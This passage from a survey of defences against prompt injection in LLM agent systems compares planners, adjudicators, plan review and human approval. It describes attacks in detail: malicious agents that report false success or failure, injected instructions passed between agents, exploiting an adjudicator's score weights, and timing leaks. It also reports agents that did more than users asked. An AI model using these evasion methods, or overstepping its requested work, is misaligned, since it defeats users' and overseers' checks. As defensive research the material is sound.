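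The free-text version gives the clearest evidence that the templates help, because nothing else about the system changes. On gpt-5.6-sol, successful attacks rose from 63 to 199 when the planner could read the agents' explanations. In a separate test, the malicious agent always reported failure, so it could succeed only by influencing the repair. Kaer had its lowest attack success rate in this test on every model. On the GPT models, the free-text version had about twice as many successful attacks in this test as when the agent always reported success.

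ControlValve and Kaer tend to stop different attacks. On gpt-5.6-sol, a planted script that sends files to an outsider ran in 1% of trials against ControlValve and 7% against Kaer. But attackers got ControlValve to leave out a necessary agent in 80% of trials and to finish early in 59%. Both attacks always failed against Kaer. ControlValve's rules apply to the instructions it gives agents, so they can't detect a missing step.

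Kaer's designers built the Cintra benchmark, which probably favours their system. Every task in Cintra has an obstacle that the request doesn't mention, and a policy drawn up from the request is bound to do badly on those. On gpt-5.6-sol, ControlValve still completed more of the tasks with unknown data than Kaer did, 75% to 55%. Kaer's advantage on that model came from the tasks with unreliable agents and tools, where it completed 92% and ControlValve 48%. The utility scores also come from only 14 different tasks, and Kaer solved the same eight on both GPT models.

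### Where Kaer falls short

Most of the six tasks that Kaer couldn't solve on the GPT models needed information that no template can express. For example, an agent may find where the missing data is, but it can't tell the planner. Magentic-One completed these tasks because its coordinator reads every reply in full. More templates could cover common cases, but a list long enough to describe any location would bring back the problem of free text.

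The remaining unsolved task was to summarise a month of customer complaints from a mailbox and a database. The first plan missed some of the sources, but each agent followed its instructions and reported success. Kaer repairs a plan only after a subtask fails, so the planner never reconsidered the plan. Such undetected failures were more common on deepseek-v4-pro, whose agents often reported success despite incomplete or incorrect results. In about a third of its failed trials without attacks, every agent reported success.

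A malicious agent can fail silently on purpose by skipping its work and replying "Done". With gpt-5.6-sol, this attack succeeded in 34% of trials on Kaer, more than any other attack on that system. It never worked on Magentic-One with the same model, because the coordinator detected that the work was missing.

An agent can also report success and put an injected instruction in its result, which another agent then reads and follows using that second agent's own permissions. The planner isn't involved, so restricting its information doesn't help. On deepseek-v4-pro, attacks that used planted scripts succeeded in more than half of trials. Mallick and colleagues treat threats that spread through results as outside what Kaer defends against, but still count them in its scores.

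They then tested an extra check in which a language model judges whether each result meets the instructions. If a result fails, the model picks one or more templates, and the planner repairs the plan as usual. A malicious agent might fool this model but would gain little. If the model wrongly accepts a result, Kaer carries on as it would have without the check. If it rejects a result, the planner receives only templates the agent could have reported itself.

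When the malicious agent always reported success, the check raised security from 86.6% to 96.8% on gpt-5.6-sol and from 87.0% to 96.8% on gpt-5.6-terra. On deepseek-v4-pro, successful attacks fell to about a sixth of their previous number. The check also caught honest mistakes, so when there were no attacks, deepseek-v4-pro completed 38 of 70 tasks instead of 29, as many as with ControlValve.

Most of the remaining attacks involved reassigning a subtask. A malicious agent can claim to lack a capability, and the planner may then choose the agent the attacker wanted. An agent could also claim that an input is missing so that it receives another agent's results. Mallick and colleagues argue that this does limited harm, because an honest failure could have led to the same repair and the agent can receive only results that the policies allow. They didn't measure how much an attacker who knew the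 list of templates could gain this way.

### Letting a model approve deviations

A third approach lets the agent depart from its plan if a model rates the departure as reasonable. *Cognitive Control Architecture (CCA)* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that first turns the user's request into an "Intent Graph" of planned tool calls. An ordinary agent then proposes one call at a time, reading results as it goes. Software checks that each call follows the last approved one on the graph, and that its arguments come from the user's request or an approved earlier step.

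If a call fails either check, an adjudicator gives it a score between 0 and 1:

S = 0.1 × S_sem + 0.7 × S_causal + 0.1 × S_prov + 0.1 × (1 − S_risk).

S_sem measures how similar the call and its stated justification are to the user's goal. S_causal is a language model's estimate of how necessary the call is. S_prov rates how far to trust the source that prompted the call, and S_risk is a fixed rating of how much harm the tool could do. With a score of at least 0.5, the call goes ahead and joins the graph, and the software treats it as part of the plan from then on. Otherwise the agent has to propose something else.

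The weights leave most of the decision to the language model. If the model sets S_causal to 0.72, that term alone contributes 0.504, which is enough for approval whatever the other three values are. The risk rating makes little difference, since the gap between reading a file (0.1) and transferring money (1.0) changes the total by only 0.09. The rating also doesn't depend on the arguments, so payments of £5 and £50,000 count as equally risky.

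Unlike SPA's interpreter, CCA can add a step to a plan if a model scores the step highly enough. The model's input includes the latest tool output, where an injected instruction would appear. CCA therefore can't guarantee that untrusted text won't add a call, and it relies on the model to recognise attacks. *PlanGuard* relies on a model in a similar way, but CCA also adds the approved call to the plan, so one wrong decision can affect later checks. Kaer's planner can add steps too, but it receives no text from any agent, and every new plan must still satisfy the policies.

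CCA reduces the agent's utility very little. When there were no attacks, an agent using DeepSeek-V3.1 completed 87.6% of AgentDojo tasks with CCA and 89.7% without it. CCA also reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 12.0% to 0.3%. Three of the four succeeded less than 3% of the time even without a defence, so the strongest kind is the better test. CCA reduced its success rate from 41.3% to 0.8%.

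On another model, Kimi K2, the results depended heavily on S_causal, the term based on the adjudicating model's opinion. With the full score, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time. When Liang and colleagues removed S_causal, the rate rose to 5.0%, and the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 82.5% to 66.5%. Removing any of the other three terms had much less effect.

AgentDojo's standard attacks weren't designed to persuade an adjudicator, so these figures don't measure how well CCA would resist adaptive attacks like those of Nasr and colleagues. Liang and colleagues expect the system to be less useful for open-ended tasks, where a planner can't write a full graph at the start. More of the agent's calls would then depend on the adjudicator. The design also lets the adjudicator ask the user about a doubtful call, but in the tests it could only approve or block one.

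## Human approval of plans and the measurement of autonomy

If a user asks an agent to delete an old project folder and the planner picks the wrong folder, the interpreter deletes it.

Most published guarantees don't cover flaws in the plan itself. Dongol assumes a trusted planner, so even the fence theorem doesn't show that a plan is right. Foerster and colleagues assume that an attacker can't access or modify the planner. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* assumes that the user, the planner and the tools are trusted, as FIDES and CaMeL do, and excludes errors such as misunderstanding the task. A planner that attackers can't reach can still make mistakes or have aims of its own. The usual remedy is to have a person read the plan before it runs.

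### What a reviewer can see in a plan

An ordinary agent asks for approval one action at a time, so the person approving the third call can't know what the seventh will be. Several approvals that each look harmless can add up to something the user would have refused, which is the problem described in the title of *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). A reviewer with the full plan for the schedule task can see, before the agent reads anything, that the calendar's contents will go into an email and who will receive it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that laying out control flow and data flow in this way could make human checks more efficient.

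In SPA, Girrens and Wang require two notes on every tool call and every query to the quarantined model. One gives the reason for the step and the other describes what its result means. The planner writes both from trusted input, so a planted calendar entry can't affect the wording. But a planner that misunderstands the request will probably misdescribe the step too. If the note reads "Send the schedule to the user's boss" and the address belongs to the wrong John Doe, the reviewer has to check the address to catch the mistake.

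A plan also leaves out values that the agent hasn't read yet. The reviewer can see that a payment will use the account number on an invoice, but can't see the number. Long plans are hard to review, and few users would read one in full just to have an agent change a setting. Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo averaged 52 lines of code, while their own plans for operating a computer averaged 213.

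### Plan review in current products

Several coding agents now offer a planning stage. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a plan mode in which the model reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, edits normally stay blocked until the user approves the plan. The user can edit the plan directly or ask for changes. Approving it switches the session to another mode, such as one in which the user approves each edit, or auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place.

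GitHub Copilot works similarly. Microsoft's *Plan work with agents in VS Code* describes a card where the user can comment on a plan, reject it, approve it without running it, or have the agent implement it. GitHub (2026) announced a planning agent for Visual Studio that explores the code with read-only tools, saves its plan as a text file and passes the plan to the regular agent. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes an agent that also drafts a plan for approval before editing anything.

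Microsoft's *What is GitHub Copilot plan mode* calls the review a mandatory gate between planning and implementation. The gate controls when the agent may start, but neither Anthropic's nor Microsoft's documentation describes any check that later actions match the approved plan. Microsoft warns VS Code users that approving a plan and approving tool actions are "separate decisions". An approved plan can also be attached to a new session, where the agent reads it as part of the prompt. The model will usually follow the plan, but no interpreter enforces its steps. Auto mode tries to block actions that go beyond the user's request, though it relies on a model to judge which actions do.

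These agents also read the project before they plan, because they can't plan a change to code without looking at it. An instruction planted in a file can therefore influence the plan, and the reviewer has to notice any step it adds. If the reviewer misses that step, strict enforcement would only ensure that the agent carries it out.

Outside coding, approval mostly concerns single actions. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June. ChatGPT's chat mode asked the user to approve every action covered by its permission settings, and the researchers found no way to approve any in advance. They also found no way to set permissions for the remote browser that ChatGPT's agent mode controls. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 production systems asked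 for approval during a task. As of April, none of the systems let users label data by trust level.

### Approving a tool and approving a call

An approval can cover any use of a tool or only one exact call, and Dongol compares the two kinds of approval using two small agents. Each agent repeatedly reads an email, gets Alice's approval for a reply and sends it. Each agent's memory also holds private data that the plan never sends.

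In the first example, Tool Approval, Alice's approval permits the next email, whatever it contains. The model follows an instruction in an attacker's message and tries to email the private data just after Alice has approved her reply. The monitor allows the injected email because the approval is still unused. That email uses up the approval, so the monitor then blocks Alice's real reply.

In Call Approval, Alice approves the exact arguments, and the monitor blocks any email that doesn't match them, including an injected one. Dongol proved that this is secure against every injection that tries to send an email, provided that the model can't keep obeying injections forever and the attacker can't time the agent's steps. Under the same condition on the model, every reply Alice approves also gets sent.

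An attacker who can time the steps may still learn whether the private data equals the approved reply, but nothing else about it, so this leak is much smaller than the one in Tool Approval. Suppose the private data is a single "yes" or "no", and Alice approves the reply "yes". If the private value is also "yes", the injected email matches the approved one and goes out a step early. If the value is "no", the monitor blocks the injected email and the reply goes out at its usual time. The attacker receives the same message either way, but its timing reveals the private value.

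Approving exact calls protects users only if they understand what they approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a user asked to approve `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Permissions can also allow actions outside the task. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within the allowed workspace but did more than they were asked to do.

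### Measuring autonomy

If people have to approve fewer actions, an agent is more useful, and a benchmark that only counts completed tasks misses this benefit. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* therefore proposes measuring autonomy: the share of consequential actions that an agent can take without human approval while remaining secure. In practice, it uses two related measures. For each task i, let v(i) be the number of calls that the security policy doesn't allow without approval. Then

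approval load = Σ v(i), summed over the completed tasks, and

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(i) ≤ k) / (number of tasks).

TCR stands for task completion rate. If an agent completes one task with no approvals, completes another with two approvals, and fails a third, its approval load is 2, its TCR@0 is 1/3, and its TCR@2 is 2/3.

The paper argues that earlier studies overstated the drawbacks of defences because they compared a protected agent that could never ask for help with an unprotected one that could do anything. Products such as Copilot normally ask before consequential actions, so a fairer comparison would let both agents ask.

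The researchers also built PRUDENTIA, an agent designed to need fewer approvals. It extends FIDES, whose planner isn't shown the policies. The FIDES planner may therefore open a hidden variable unnecessarily and then need approval for every sensitive call that follows. PRUDENTIA's planner can see the policies and labels. Before opening a variable, it is meant to explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it will make next. It can then ask the user to endorse the data, or open the variable without asking if no sensitive call will follow. The planner can't skip a required approval, because ordinary software determines when the policy requires one.

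In one test task, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a link to reset a password. PRUDENTIA opened the calendar entries and an email without asking, because it only had to show the user some text. The inbox also contained an email from a suspicious AOL address. The agent picked the right email, but the policy treats displaying text as harmless, so it wouldn't have stopped the agent from showing the wrong link.

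On AgentDojo, the benefit depended on the model. The ordinary agent in this table needs approval for every consequential call, and the others only for calls that fail the label checks. The figures are averages over five runs without attacks:

| Agent | GPT-5: completed | GPT-5: completed without approval | GPT-5: approval load | GPT-4o: completed | GPT-4o: completed without approval | GPT-4o: approval load |
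|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 | 72.2% | 28.0% | 59.4 |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 | 72.2% | 38.4% | 39.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 | 56.3% | 50.3% | 7.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 | 61.4% | 42.5% | 23.8 |

With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA completed more tasks than the ordinary agent and needed fewer approvals, about one for every 11 completed tasks compared with about three for every four. With the older GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA needed three times as many approvals as FIDES and completed fewer tasks on its own. Both systems completed fewer tasks than the ordinary agent. FIDES's approval load with GPT-4o is low partly because the measure ignores approvals on tasks that the agent fails to complete. PRUDENTIA also cost more with GPT-4o, at roughly 4 to 6 cents per task compared with about 1 cent or less for the ordinary agent with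 labels.

The second benchmark, WASP, tests agents that use simulated copies of GitLab and Reddit. The user asks the agent to comment on a post or upvote it, and attackers plant instructions in posts. Across four models, attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, but never diverted PRUDENTIA. PRUDENTIA needed no approvals, while the ordinary agent averaged 1.0 to 3.7 per task because it had to ask before each click or keystroke. PRUDENTIA also completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent with every model. On Reddit with o4-mini, it completed 63.9% and the ordinary agent 36.1%, partly because planted instructions often confused the ordinary agent. These tasks suit PRUDENTIA unusually well, since an agent can comment or upvote without reading untrusted text.

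Both measures treat a call that passes the label checks as needing no approval. The researchers acknowledge that this is true only for security. A label can't show that a model misunderstood the user, so some of the approvals that PRUDENTIA avoids might have let the user catch an honest mistake.

### Approval fatigue

The AgentDojo results also rely on a person to stop any harmful call that reaches them, but recent evidence suggests that people often don't. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, though most prompts are probably for safe commands, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test how carefully people read the prompts, Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers that replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Testers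 caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it was presenting auto mode as a replacement for these prompts. But other evidence is consistent with the result. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompts were uninformative. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver, not growing trust.

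One response is to replace the human approver with a model. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the tester study. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

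Wang and colleagues argue that human participation is still necessary because a model judge can be fooled by the same injections as the agent and can't account for preferences the user never stated. Anthropic reduces the first risk by hiding tool results from the classifier. The problem of unstated preferences remains, but a person who approves prompts without reading them doesn't express any preferences either. Wang and colleagues also cite the widespread use of approval prompts as evidence that they work. Widespread use is poor evidence that people read the prompts, and the argument is weaker now that Claude Code uses automatic review by default.

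Asking people fewer and more meaningful questions seems more promising than either extreme. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They evidently pay more attention to plans, but they may reject many over design choices, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how many harmful plans they would catch. Reviewing a plan also takes only one decision per task, unless the agent replans. Asking for approval again after every revision would bring back frequent prompts. Kaer avoids most of these by asking only when a repair needs a capability the user hasn't already authorised.
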